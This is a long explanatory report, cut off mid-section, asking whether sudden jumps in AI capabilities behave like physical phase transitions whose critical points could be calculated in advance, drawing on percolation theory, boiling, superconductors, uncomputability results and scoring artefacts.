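# Computable critical points and the prediction of dangerous AI capability jumps

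## What a phase transition is and why it might make capability jumps predictable

A capability jump is a large rise in an AI model's performance on a task over a small increase in the model's size or training. Researchers often call these jumps phase transitions, after physical changes of state such as the boiling of water. For many materials, physicists can calculate or measure in advance the conditions under which the change will happen. If capability jumps are changes of the same kind, researchers might be able to work out the size or amount of training at which the next one will happen before any model reaches it. Such predictions would matter most for abilities that can do harm, such as breaking into computer systems.

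### A jump in arithmetic

The usual example is addition. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, is a family of language models, neural networks trained to predict the next piece of a text. The models differ in their number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Google's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (2022) reports that the smaller GPT-3 models, from 100 million parameters up, did little better than chance at adding numbers of several digits, and that performance jumped at 13 billion parameters. Performance on sums with four or five digits did not jump until the largest model, with 175 billion parameters. LaMDA, a family of models from Google, made a similar jump in arithmetic at 68 billion.

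Those last figures come from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which collected many such cases and called them emergent abilities. The idea of emergence goes back to the physicist Philip Anderson, whose 1972 essay "More Is Different" argued that large systems can behave in ways their parts do not. The 2022 paper defines an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack. Taken literally, this also covers an ability that grows slowly and steadily with size. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the definition doesn't mention suddenness or unpredictability, though the paper's claims depend on both.

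The textbook-style account in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses this definition, with the word "suddenly" added, and also reports the objection that some jumps result from how testers score the answers. Physicists use "emergence" even more loosely. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a survey that runs from physics to sociology, defines it by novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack. The survey lists discontinuity and unpredictability among the traits that people associate with emergence but that nobody has shown to be necessary or sufficient for it. "Capability jump" is therefore the safer term for a sudden rise.

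Wei and colleagues describe a case that shows why these rises are hard to forecast. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one worked example, GPT-3 scored no better than chance, even at 175 billion parameters. GPT-3's developers suggested that the network's design or the training objective might be the problem, and proposed a different design. Google then trained PaLM, a model of the same general design with 540 billion parameters, and it beat chance. The flat part of the curve had shown no visible sign that more scale would be enough.

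A more recent case involves an ability with obvious potential for harm. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared how well two of them could turn flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits, working programs that use a flaw to take over part of the machine. Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In a rerun, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, also reports a step up over earlier models, though in a field that was already improving fast. A comparison of two finished models cannot show how small an increase in scale would have produced the change. It is therefore weaker evidence of a jump in the strict sense than a comparison across a series of graded model sizes would be, though that may not matter much to anyone who has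 to defend a browser.

### Boiling water and connected networks

A phase transition is a change in the state of a large system that becomes perfectly sharp at a definite value of some quantity as the system grows without limit. Physicists vary this quantity, called the control parameter, and measure another, called the order parameter, to tell the two states apart.

When a pan of water is heated at sea level, the control parameter is temperature and the order parameter can be density. Between 20 °C and 99 °C, the density falls by about four per cent. At 100 °C the water turns to steam, and the density drops by a factor of roughly 1,600. Boiling is a first-order transition, meaning that the order parameter jumps. In such a transition, the old phase can also persist beyond the transition point. For example, very clean water in a smooth cup can stay liquid above 100 °C for a while and then boil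 violently.

Other transitions have no jump in this sense. One example is a network formed by drawing links between randomly chosen pairs of a million points. The control parameter is the average number of links per point, and the order parameter is the share of all points in the largest connected cluster. While the average is below one, the points form small separate clusters, and the largest contains a negligible share. Above one, the largest cluster holds about 18 per cent of the points at an average of 1.1 links, 58 per cent at 1.5 and 80 per cent at 2. This transition, which physicists call percolation, is continuous because the order parameter grows from zero without a jump, although it grows steeply at first.

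The clause about unlimited growth matters in both examples. With only a hundred points, the rise in the largest cluster is blurred, and its position shifts somewhat each time someone redraws the links. With a million points, the curve has a visible corner at one. No real system is infinite, but a pan of water contains so many molecules that the blur is far too small to notice.

In this report, a critical point is the value of the control parameter at which a transition happens. Physicists often use the term more narrowly. Water boils at 100 °C under one atmosphere of pressure and at higher temperatures under higher pressures, so its boiling points form a line on a chart of temperature against pressure. The line ends at about 374 °C and 218 atmospheres, where liquid and steam become indistinguishable. In the narrower sense, only that end point is water's critical point, but here 100 °C at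 one atmosphere counts as one too.

A critical point is always a value under stated conditions. The boiling point of water, for example, depends on pressure, and in a town 1,900 metres above sea level it is about 93 °C. Wei and colleagues similarly warn that an ability may appear in a smaller model than the one they list, or with less computation, if the training data are better.

### What developers measure when they train a model

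To carry the idea over to neural networks, one needs the quantities that could play the part of temperature or density.

Loss is the average prediction error that training reduces. For a language model, it is usually the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. The loss would be about 1.39 if the model always gave the right token a probability of one quarter, and about 0.69 if it always gave it a probability of one half.

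A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss or performance changes with model size, data or computation. A common form is *L* = *E* + *A*/*C*^α, where *L* is the loss, *C* is the amount of computation, and researchers fit the constants *E*, *A* and α to models they have already trained. These curves are very smooth, and Wei and colleagues cite fits that span more than seven orders of magnitude. They are still only empirical regularities, as *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes, and they could break down at scales that nobody has tried. The loss can also fall smoothly while performance on addition improves abruptly, because addition makes up a tiny part of the text a model learns to predict.

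Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For language models, it is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. OpenAI trained the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, which gives 6 × 13 billion × 300 billion, or 2.3 × 10²² operations. Wei and colleagues report the same figure for the jump in three-digit addition.

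Jumps also happen within the training of a single model. One abrupt change that comes up often in the research is the formation of induction heads. These are parts of a transformer, the network design behind most current language models, that continue patterns seen earlier in the text. For example, after "A B C A B" an induction head raises the probability of "C". In the models that Catherine Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022, induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The models became much better at using earlier text in the same window, but the overall loss curve showed only a small bump.

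The other is grokking, in which a model suddenly improves on unseen examples long after it has fitted its training examples. Researchers have seen it mostly in small networks that learn closed tasks such as modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. Such a network first solves all its training problems but gets nearly all new ones wrong. After many more training steps with no visible progress, it gets the new ones right too.

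### One phrase, opposite conclusions

In a November 2026 review of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez and colleagues treat phase transitions as a safety concern because such changes make it harder to predict which abilities a model will acquire. Since a little more training can bring a new capability, they reason, tests on a half-trained model offer limited assurance about the finished one, and scaling laws fitted to small models are of limited help with large ones. Wei and colleagues had used "phase transition" in a similar sense, for a change that someone observing smaller systems would not have foreseen.

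Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) draw the opposite lesson in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*. They write that predicting when a new behaviour appears is "the whole point of the theory of phase transitions". They trained small transformers on an artificial language and used percolation theory to predict how one of the capability jumps would move when they changed the language. They also have a practical motive, because risk-based AI regulation assumes that somebody can say in advance what a system will be able to do.

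Part of the disagreement is about what "phase transition" means. Barez and colleagues say they use the term broadly, for any qualitative shift in a model's behaviour or internal workings, whether or not it is discontinuous. A shift in that sense need not have a critical point to calculate. Lubana and colleagues want the term to be used as it is in physics, with a control parameter and an order parameter that tracks the formation of a specific structure.

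The two camps also have different methods of prediction in mind, extrapolation and theory. Someone who measures the density of water from 20 °C to 90 °C and extends the curve will miss the boiling point, but could find it in a table. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) illustrates both methods. It gives a mathematical theory of a single attention head, the component that lets a transformer draw on earlier text, and treats the start of copying as a phase transition in the amount of training data. For the standard kind of attention, the transition is first-order. The theory contains a threshold for it, but the paper calls its onset "intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities" because nothing measurable changes beforehand.

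It is still unclear how far this applies beyond small models. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers disagree about how unpredictable capability jumps are and don't yet know whether new methods will make them easier to forecast.

### The argument in four premises

The hopeful reading supports an argument about safety. CSET imagines models that suddenly become able to find and exploit critical software flaws at a certain scale, and observes that this would be harder to handle than predictable progress. If researchers knew the scale beforehand, much of that difficulty would go away. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

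1. Capability jumps are phase transitions in the strict sense. Each has a control parameter, an order parameter and a definite value at which the change becomes perfectly sharp as the system grows.
2. Researchers can know these critical points before any model reaches them, by calculation or by measurement on other systems.
3. Crossing the critical point is what makes a model dangerous.
4. Forecasters know the future path of the control parameter, that is, how much compute, data or training the coming models will have.

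From these it follows that researchers can date dangerous jumps in advance.

Let *x** be the critical point and *x*(*t*) the value of the control parameter that the most advanced model has reached at time *t*. The jump comes at time *t**, when *x*(*t**) = *x**. The warning time is the calendar time from when people first know that the jump is coming until *t**.

A kettle meets all four conditions. Boiling is a phase transition, and anyone can look up the boiling point of water. Suppose the only hazard is water boiling over. If the kettle starts at 20 °C and warms by 10 °C a minute, it will reach 100 °C in eight minutes, so a cook who knows this at the start has eight minutes' warning.

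For AI models, the first premise guarantees that *x** exists, and the second supplies its value. The fourth turns that value into a date. Without it, researchers might know the exact amount of compute at which a jump will occur but not when a developer will use that much. If only the third premise fails, the calculation still gives the date of a change in the model, but the danger may come earlier, later or not at all.

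## How physicists learn where a transition lies

The argument's second premise is that researchers can know a critical point before any model reaches it. Even the values now listed in tables, such as water's, first had to be determined. Physicists derive some critical points exactly, compute others to a limited number of decimal places and measure the rest. Theorists have also built artificial systems whose transitions no general method can locate. Every successful method requires some knowledge of the system, so whether it could work for a neural network depends on whether researchers have that kind of knowledge about the network.

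### A threshold derived from symmetry

In bond percolation on the square lattice, each short line between neighbouring corners of an endless sheet of graph paper is a bond. Each bond is open with probability *p*, independently of the others, and otherwise closed. The control parameter is *p*, and the order parameter is the chance that a given corner belongs to an infinite cluster of open bonds. The critical point, or threshold, is the value of *p* above which an infinite cluster exists. Early results by John Hammersley placed it between 0.35 and 0.65. *A short proof of the Harris-Kesten Theorem* (Bollobás and Riordan, 2008) shows that it is exactly 1/2.

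The argument uses a second square lattice, shifted by half a square both across and down, so that each of its bonds crosses exactly one bond of the first. A bond of the second lattice counts as open when the bond it crosses is closed, so it is open with probability 1 − *p*. Consider a rectangle of the first lattice that is *n* + 1 squares wide and *n* high. If an open path joins its left and right sides, no open path in the second lattice can run from top to bottom, because the two would have to cross. If no open path joins the left and right sides, the closed bonds that block it are crossed by an open top-to-bottom path in the second lattice. Exactly one of the two paths exists, so their probabilities add up to one.

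The matching rectangle of the second lattice has the same shape, rotated 90 degrees. At *p* = 1/2, bonds in both lattices are equally likely to be open, so the two crossing probabilities are equal, and each is 1/2 whatever the size of the rectangle. A very large rectangle almost never has a crossing below the threshold and almost always has one above it. The natural candidate for the threshold is therefore *p* = 1/2, where the chance of a crossing stays at one half for every size.

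Bollobás and Riordan warn that this is easy to mistake for a proof. The symmetry is the reason the threshold is 1/2, but proving it rigorously took twenty years. In 1960 Theodore Harris proved that there is no infinite cluster at *p* = 1/2. A shorter version of the proof uses ever larger square rings around a point. At *p* = 1/2, each ring has at least a fixed chance of containing a complete loop of open bonds. With infinitely many rings, at least one is certain to contain a loop, and a loop in one lattice encloses the point's cluster in the other. In 1980 Harry Kesten proved the harder half, that an infinite cluster exists at every *p* above 1/2.

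*The computation of generalized percolation critical polynomials by the deletion-contraction algorithm* (2012) explains a related condition that gives the threshold of some lattices built from triangles. At the threshold, the chance that a triangle's bonds connect all three corners equals the chance that they connect none. On the triangular lattice, all three corners connect if at least two of the three bonds are open, and none connect if all three are closed. So *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) = (1 − *p*)³, which simplifies to *p*³ − 3*p* + 1 = 0. The threshold is the solution between zero and one, about 0.3473.

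Most lattices lack the necessary symmetry. Nobody has an exact threshold for bond percolation on the ordinary cubic lattice, for example, though numerical work puts it near 0.2488. Mathematicians can still prove things about such transitions without knowing the exact threshold. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude, under a researcher's direction, produced a computer-checked proof that no infinite cluster exists exactly at the threshold, for the square lattice and its counterparts in every higher dimension. The transition is therefore continuous in all of them. *Notes on Kozma and Nitzan's proof of $\theta(p_c)=0$* (2026) covers the argument. Five mathematicians in Zurich also proved that a broad class of networks changes abruptly past a critical point, according to Quanta Magazine's *‘Stunning’ Percolation Proof Solves Decades-Old Puzzle About Phase Transitions* (2026). Theorems of this kind support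 the first premise for the systems they cover, but the value of the critical point has to be found separately.

### A threshold computed from small grids

A small change to the rules gives a problem with no known exact answer. In site percolation, each corner of the graph paper, or site, is full with probability *p* and otherwise empty, and two neighbouring sites connect when both are full. *Exact percolation probabilities for a square lattice* (2022) notes that no one knows the exact site threshold even on the square lattice, the simplest one. The best numerical value is 0.59274605079210, with an uncertainty of 2 in the last digit.

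That precision comes from finite-size scaling, which uses the gradual transitions of small systems to locate the sharp transition of an infinite one. The smallest useful grid has two rows and two columns. A path crosses it from top to bottom if at least one column is full, which has probability 1 − (1 − *p*²)², or 2*p*² − *p*⁴. This probability is 25 per cent at *p* = 0.37, 50 per cent at 0.54 and 75 per cent at 0.71. It rises more steeply on larger grids, and on an infinite grid it would jump from 0 to 100 per cent at the threshold.

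Near the threshold *p*c, the typical cluster width grows as 1/|*p* − *p*c|^ν, where ν is 4/3 in two dimensions. If the typical cluster is wider than the grid, the grid cannot show whether *p* is slightly off the threshold. The blurred range of *p* therefore shrinks with the grid width *n* in proportion to 1/*n*^(1/ν), or 1/*n*^(3/4). Making the grid ten times as wide divides the width of the blurred range by about 5.6.

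Mertens (2021), in *Exact Percolation Probability on the Square Lattice*, computed the crossing probability exactly for grids up to 24 by 24. Such a grid has 2⁵⁷⁶ patterns of full and empty sites, far too many to list. Mertens's algorithm instead adds one site at a time and tracks only how the sites along the growing edge connect. The number of cases then grows by a factor of about 2.6 with each extra column.

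Each grid gives two estimates of the threshold. The first is the *p* at which its crossing probability is one half, and the second is the *p* at which its crossing probability equals that of the next smaller grid. Scaling theory implies that, for large grids, the errors in both estimates shrink in proportion to 1/*n*^(7/4), have opposite signs, and have sizes in the ratio three to four. An average that weights the first estimate by 4/7 and the second by 3/7 therefore cancels most of the error.

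| Grid width | Crossing probability of one half | Same probability as next smaller grid | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.541196 | 0.618034 | 0.574127 |
| 6 | 0.579703 | 0.609209 | 0.592348 |
| 12 | 0.588212 | 0.598724 | 0.592718 |
| 24 | 0.591276 | 0.594704 | 0.592745 |
| Infinite | 0.592746 | 0.592746 | 0.592746 |

The first estimate from the largest grid is off by about 0.0015, while the weighted average is off by less than 0.000001. Mertens also fitted the smaller corrections and reached a value that agrees with the best one to eleven decimal places. The data from small systems would have been much less useful without a theory of how their errors shrink.

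Before such methods took over, most estimates came from simulation, in which a computer fills large grids at random and checks for crossings. A 1967 simulation on a 250 by 250 grid gave 0.591, which is within 0.3 per cent of the modern figure and would usually have been accurate enough for a forecast. Ziff (2011), in *Results for a critical threshold, the correction-to-scaling exponent and susceptibility amplitude ratio*, estimated that precision had improved by about one digit per decade. Exact solutions of small systems then sped up this progress, and the fourteen-digit value comes from Jacobsen's *Critical points of Potts and O($N$) models from eigenvalue identities* (2015).

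Theory has also given a wrong threshold. One method approximates thresholds by the roots of polynomials calculated from small pieces of a lattice. For bond percolation, its error is typically only about 10⁻⁷ when the pieces are as large as the largest tried for site percolation on the square lattice. For that site problem, *Transfer matrix computation of generalised critical polynomials in percolation* (2012) reports an error of about 3.5 × 10⁻⁴, thousands of times larger, and simulations decisively rule the prediction out. Researchers could detect the error only because they had an independent way to find the threshold.

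None of these computed values has been proven, since each extrapolation assumes a pattern for the corrections. *Rigorous confidence intervals for critical probabilities* describes a random procedure that provably gives a correct range with a stated probability. An earlier use of the method put the site threshold between 0.5919 and 0.5935 with 99.99 per cent confidence. That range is far wider than the uncertainty on the extrapolated value, but it is narrow enough for most practical purposes.

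### What different systems share

The exponent 4/3 in these calculations for site percolation on the square lattice also applies to bond percolation and to the triangular and honeycomb lattices. Physicists use the term universality when very different systems share the same exponents near a continuous transition. Close to the threshold, clusters become much larger than the lattice spacing, and the local arrangement of sites stops affecting how quantities grow or shrink. The exponents still depend on the number of dimensions, so three-dimensional lattices have different ones.

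Universality does not extend to the position of the transition. These are the bond thresholds of five two-dimensional lattices:

| Lattice | Bonds at each site | Bond threshold | How it is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangular | 6 | 0.3473 | Exact |
| Square | 4 | 0.5000 | Exact |
| Kagome (triangles and hexagons) | 4 | 0.5244 | Numerical |
| Honeycomb | 3 | 0.6527 | Exact |
| 3-12 (triangles and twelve-sided polygons) | 3 | 0.7404 | Numerical |

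In all five lattices, the share of sites in the infinite cluster grows as (*p* − *p*c)^(5/36) just above the threshold, yet the highest threshold is more than twice the lowest. The number of bonds at each site explains much of the spread. As a rule of thumb, two divided by that number gives the threshold to within about five per cent for the first four lattices. For the 3-12 lattice it gives 0.67, which is ten per cent too low and the same value it gives for the honeycomb.

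Thresholds vary even more when sites can connect over longer distances. *Site percolation on square and simple cubic lattices with extended neighborhoods* (2020) considers a square lattice in which every site has 44 neighbours instead of four. It finds the threshold by simulation, using the standard two-dimensional exponents, which are known exactly. The threshold is about 0.0958, less than a sixth of the value with four neighbours.

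The same holds for real fluids. The difference in density between liquid and vapour vanishes with the same exponent in carbon dioxide as in water, but near 31 °C instead of 374 °C. So if researchers showed that a capability jump belonged to a known class of continuous transitions, they would know the shape of the curve near the critical point but would still have to find the point itself. For a first-order transition such as ordinary boiling, universality doesn't give the shape either.

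### Boiling points and superconductors

People measured the boiling point of water with thermometers long before they had a theory of molecules. Theory became useful for predicting, from a measured value, what the boiling point would be under conditions where nobody had measured it.

At the boiling point, liquid and vapour have the same free energy per mole, the quantity that decides which phase is stable. If the pressure changes, the temperature must change too for the two to stay equal. This requirement gives the Clausius–Clapeyron relation, d*P*/d*T* = *L*/(*T*Δ*v*). Here *P* is pressure, *T* is temperature in kelvin, *L* is the heat that turns one mole of liquid into vapour, and Δ*v* is the increase in volume. The liquid's volume is negligible beside the vapour's, and the vapour behaves almost like an ideal gas, so Δ*v* is close to *RT*/*P*, where *R* is the gas constant. If *L* is treated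 as constant, the relation becomes

ln(*P*₂/*P*₁) = −(*L*/*R*)(1/*T*₂ − 1/*T*₁).

For water, *L* is about 40,700 joules per mole and *R* is 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin, so *L*/*R* is about 4,890 kelvin. The known point is 373.15 kelvin, or 100 °C, at one atmosphere. In La Paz, at about 3,600 metres, the pressure is roughly 0.64 atmospheres, and the formula gives 361 kelvin, or about 88 °C. On the summit of Everest, at about a third of an atmosphere, it gives 71 °C. Near sea level, the boiling point falls by a little over three degrees per kilometre of altitude.

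The calculation required measurements of the boiling point at one pressure and the heat of vaporisation. Predicting one language model's critical point from another's would require an equivalent of the Clausius–Clapeyron relation, a rule for how the point moves when the design or training data change.

Physicists sometimes calculate where a transition lies before anyone has measured it. A superconductor loses all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. In 2014 Defang Duan and colleagues calculated that H₃S, a compound of hydrogen and sulfur, would do so at between 191 and 204 kelvin at a pressure of 200 gigapascals, nearly two million atmospheres. They looked for the most stable crystal structure, calculated how strongly its electrons interact with the vibrations of its atoms, and put the result into a formula for the transition temperature. The formula also needs the strength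 of the repulsion between electrons, which they took from a customary range, so their answer was a range too. In 2015 Mikhail Eremets's group reported a transition at 203 kelvin in compressed hydrogen sulfide. The pressure was about 155 gigapascals rather than 200, so the agreement is a little looser than it looks from the temperatures alone.

Eremets's group was following up an earlier calculation, which had predicted a transition temperature of about 80 kelvin for ordinary hydrogen sulfide, H₂S. Under pressure the sample turned into H₃S, a much better superconductor. The earlier prediction was off by more than a factor of two, largely because it was for the wrong compound.

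Physicists found the transitions in copper-oxide superconductors by making new compounds and cooling them. Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller discovered the first of these superconductors in 1986, and within about a year other groups had found a related compound with a transition at 93 kelvin. The theory that works for H₃S had not led anyone to expect such high transition temperatures.

### Transitions that no general method can locate

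In all these cases, more work could in principle have brought a better answer, but Bausch, Cubitt and Watson (2021) proved in *Uncomputability of Phase Diagrams* that this is not always so. They constructed a quantum system on a square lattice with one adjustable number, φ, comparable to the strength of a magnetic field in a real material. The interactions between neighbouring particles encode a computer program, and the binary digits of φ are its input. At its lowest energy, the lattice is in a phase whose order parameter is zero if the program eventually halts and one if it runs forever.

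Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will halt. A general method for finding the phase of these lattices could be used to decide this, so no such method exists, even given a complete description of the interactions.

The result also limits what anyone can learn from small systems. Bausch and colleagues point out that physicists often calculate the phase of a finite lattice and assume that a larger one will behave the same way. In the Bausch construction and its predecessors, the phase can change at some enormous size that no one can compute, with no sign of it at smaller sizes. Finite-size scaling works for percolation because small grids approach the infinite limit in a regular way, but not every system is guaranteed to do so.

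The 2021 system can have infinitely many transitions, but the same trouble arises with only one. *Chaitin Phase Transition* (Purcell, Li and Cubitt, 2024) describes a system that has exactly one transition as φ rises from zero to one, at a number called Chaitin's constant, Ω. This is the probability that a suitable universal computer will halt when its input is chosen at random. It equals the sum of 2^(−length) over all inputs on which the computer halts, with length counted in bits.

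One can approximate Ω from below by running the computer on more and more inputs for longer and longer, and adding the corresponding term each time it halts. The total never falls and gets arbitrarily close to Ω, but no computation can give a reliable limit on the remaining gap. A forecaster in this position could keep raising the lower bound on the critical point without ever knowing how close the bound was.

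These systems are very artificial. Bausch and colleagues say they gave their particles an unnaturally large number of internal states and tailored the interactions to the purpose. They leave open whether anything similar happens in a remotely natural material, and note that the phase may well be decidable for many common models. However, abrupt changes with size also occur in much simpler models, which is the more practical worry for anyone who extrapolates. The theorems rule out a single method for all systems, but they don't settle whether researchers can find the critical point of a particular system, such as a neural network.

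### A known model or a repeatable experiment

Physicists who found a critical point always had either an exact description of the parts and their interactions or a system on which they could repeat an experiment. The rules of a percolation model describe it completely. For H₃S, the equations governing electrons and nuclei had been known for decades. The people who first measured boiling points had no such equations, but they could boil water repeatedly.

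An exact description may be of little use if nobody can solve it. The copper oxides obey the same basic equations as H₃S, but nobody has solved those equations well enough to reliably predict the temperatures at which the oxides become superconducting. The rules of site percolation fit in a sentence, yet there is no known general formula for its threshold.

Developers of neural networks have some of each kind of knowledge. They know the network's design and the rule that updates its weights, because they wrote both, but they have no equally exact description of the text a language model learns from. They can repeat experiments cheaply on small models. The largest models are too expensive to train many times, and any future dangerous jump would occur at a scale nobody has tried yet.

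## When a capability jump counts as a phase transition

The argument's first premise is that capability jumps are phase transitions in the strict sense. If they are not, there may be no critical point to find. People who borrow the phrase from physics often leave this premise unchecked. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026), for instance, likens a difference between models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters to symmetry breaking, because the larger model represents legal problems in about 45 per cent fewer dimensions. That change may be important, but we cannot tell from two model sizes whether it happened at one point or gradually between them.

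### What the strict reading requires

Anyone who calls a capability jump a phase transition in the strict sense should be able to name its control parameter, an order parameter tied to some structure in the model, and a limit in which the change becomes perfectly sharp. The theory in *Phase Transitions in Attention* supplies all three for an attention head that must learn to copy the previous token. The control parameter is the number of training sequences. The order parameter measures how much the head concentrates on the previous token rather than attending evenly to the whole text. The change becomes perfectly sharp as a scale factor Λ, which grows with sequence length, goes to infinity.

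In this theory, the probability of ending up with a given attention pattern is proportional to e^(−Λ*s*), where *s* is low for patterns that fit the training data without large weights. Near the transition, the two main candidates are even attention and copying, and more data lowers *s* for copying relative to even attention. If the two values of *s* differ by 0.01 and Λ is 100, the better pattern is only 2.7 times as likely as the worse one, so either may occur. If Λ is 10,000, it is about 10⁴³ times as likely. In a large system, where Λ is high, the head therefore switches patterns almost exactly where the two values of *s* are equal, while in a small system the outcome is uncertain over a range of data.

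A steep curve alone does not show that a capability jump is a phase transition. In the same theory, with a simpler linear attention in place of the standard kind, the head first learns to average over the whole text and later shifts from averaging to copying. The first change is a continuous phase transition. The second can look abrupt in an experiment, but it stays smooth however large the system becomes. Physicists call such a change a crossover, and it has no critical point. Without a theory, the only way to tell a crossover from a transition is to vary the size of the system and see whether the change keeps getting sharper as the system grows.

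*Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) applies this check to grokking, the delayed improvement on unseen examples. For each system size, it plots the Binder cumulant, a measure of how the outcomes spread out, against the control parameter. At a genuine transition, the curves for different sizes should cross at a common value, and the peak in the fluctuations should keep growing with size. The results strongly disfavour a smooth crossover but don't settle whether the transition is first-order or continuous.

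Other work on grokking provides part of what is needed. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) identifies the overall size of the weights as a control parameter and measures its effect on how long grokking takes. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) uses weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights during training, and estimates from 210 small runs how strong it must be for grokking to become likely. That study also trained models of three sizes, up to 85 million parameters, but with only three strengths of weight decay, which its authors consider too few for a full test of sharpening. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, propose the coherence of words as an order parameter and report that it changes suddenly during training. They trained only one model, with 3.6 million parameters, on Shakespeare,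 so they cannot show whether the change would be sharper in a larger one.

### When size is the control parameter

In the network of randomly linked points, the control parameter is the average number of links, which is separate from the network's size, so it can be held at 1.1 while more points are added. On the usual plot of a capability jump, the horizontal axis is model size or training compute. Size is then the control parameter, and it cannot go to infinity while staying close to its critical value. Training a larger model therefore cannot sharpen a jump at 13 billion parameters, because it only adds a point further along the axis.

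A claim about scale therefore needs some other quantity that can grow without limit. For copying, this is the sequence length, *L*. The number of training sequences needed grows roughly in proportion to *L*(ln *L*)², so going from 100 tokens to 1,000 multiplies it by about 22. The transition happens at a definite value of the ratio of the number of sequences to *L*(ln *L*)², and this ratio can stay fixed while *L* grows. Proven thresholds for networks are also expressed as ratios, usually the amount of data per input dimension.

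One could try this for arithmetic in language models by increasing the number of digits. Longer sums would need larger models, so one would check whether the range of model sizes over which accuracy rises shrinks relative to the size at which the rise begins. The models in the published GPT-3 results are too widely spaced to show this, since the two largest differ in size by a factor of 13.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) also object, in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, that temperature is a single number, while "scale" stands for a vast body of interdependent text, a vast set of interdependent weights, or both. Two models with the same training compute can differ in size and in the amount and content of their training text. A critical value of compute therefore exists only if the jump depends on these factors through compute alone, or if developers hold the rest fixed.

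### Jumps made by all-or-nothing scoring

Some apparent jumps may come from the scoring method rather than the model. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that this was true of many reported emergent abilities. Exact-match scoring gives credit only if the whole answer is right. When the researchers replotted results with scores that give partial credit, they found mostly smooth improvement.

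The effect is easy to reproduce. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently. The chance of a perfect answer is then *p*¹⁰. Suppose also that each doubling of the model's size halves its loss per token, −ln *p*, starting from 1.

| Relative model size | Accuracy per token | Ten tokens all right | Twenty tokens all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
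| 2 | 61% | 0.7% | under 0.1% |
| 4 | 78% | 8% | 0.7% |
| 8 | 88% | 29% | 8% |
| 16 | 94% | 54% | 29% |
| 32 | 97% | 73% | 54% |
| 64 | 98% | 86% | 73% |

Between sizes 1 and 2, accuracy per token improves by 24 percentage points, but the exact-match score barely changes. Between sizes 8 and 16, accuracy per token improves by only 6 points, while the exact-match score improves by 25. Someone who saw only the exact-match scores might conclude that the ability appeared suddenly around size 4 or 8.

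The last column shows why this is not a phase transition even for very long answers. The scores for twenty tokens are the scores for ten, moved down by one row. Longer answers shift the rise to larger models but do not make it sharper, since going from 10 to 90 per cent always takes a 22-fold increase in size. More generally, if the loss per token falls as 1/*N*^α, where *N* is the model's size, the size at which the rise becomes visible grows as *k*^(1/α) for an answer with *k* parts. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) also gives this result.

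The same arithmetic casts some doubt on the best-known example. Krakauer and colleagues quote scores on three-digit addition of 1 per cent for a model with six billion parameters, 8 per cent at 13 billion and 80 per cent at 175 billion. If the answer has three digits and the model gets each right independently, these scores correspond to 22, 43 and 93 per cent of digits right. That is a gain of about 19 points per doubling of size over the first interval and 13 over the second, so per-digit accuracy would have been growing more slowly just as the score for whole answers rose sharply. GPT-3 does not produce numbers digit by digit, and its errors are unlikely to be independent, but the three scores are still compatible with no jump.

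### Jumps that remain under other scores

A smooth score is not necessarily a better one. Lubana and colleagues argue that a score that ignores how a task works can improve steadily without measuring progress towards doing it. Their example scores answers to 10 + 11 by averaging how far each digit is from the correct one. The answers 22 and 11 get the same score, since each has one digit that is off by one, although 22 is much closer to 21.

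Some jumps remain whichever score is used. For the copying head with standard attention, the loss itself, which is a continuous measure, drops abruptly at around 300 training sequences. Barez and colleagues conclude that scoring explains some reported jumps but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous scores, in the loss on individual examples and in the internal workings of models during training.

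Lubana and colleagues propose a definition that makes it harder to mistake an artefact for the real thing. To count as emergent, a capability has to meet three conditions:

1. Performance on a task that needs it improves nonlinearly.
2. Performance on several tasks does so at the same time.
3. The model learns a structure underlying the data that is instrumental to the capability, and the improvement goes along with the learning of that structure.

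They tested the idea on their artificial language, which has a grammar and rules about which words go together. For example, a man can walk but a telephone can't. Their transformers learned to produce grammatical sentences within about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps, they went from almost never to almost always choosing subjects, verbs and objects that fit together. The loss fell then too, and shortly afterwards the models got much better at unscrambling sentences and at writing sentences around given words. A quirk in how one test is scored could not have improved both the loss and performance on several tasks.

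The researchers treat correct grammar and fitting word choices as order parameters because each tracks a specific structure the model has learned. However, they do not mention a limit in their definition, so a jump could meet all three conditions and still be a crossover. The definition therefore rules out many artefacts but does not establish that a critical point exists.

### The same size with two outcomes

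Both sides of the dispute over scoring assume that a model of a given size either has an ability or lacks it. Developers usually train one model at each size, so they would not notice if a second training run turned out differently. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers from 200 random seeds at each size for addition and 250 for counting. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data.

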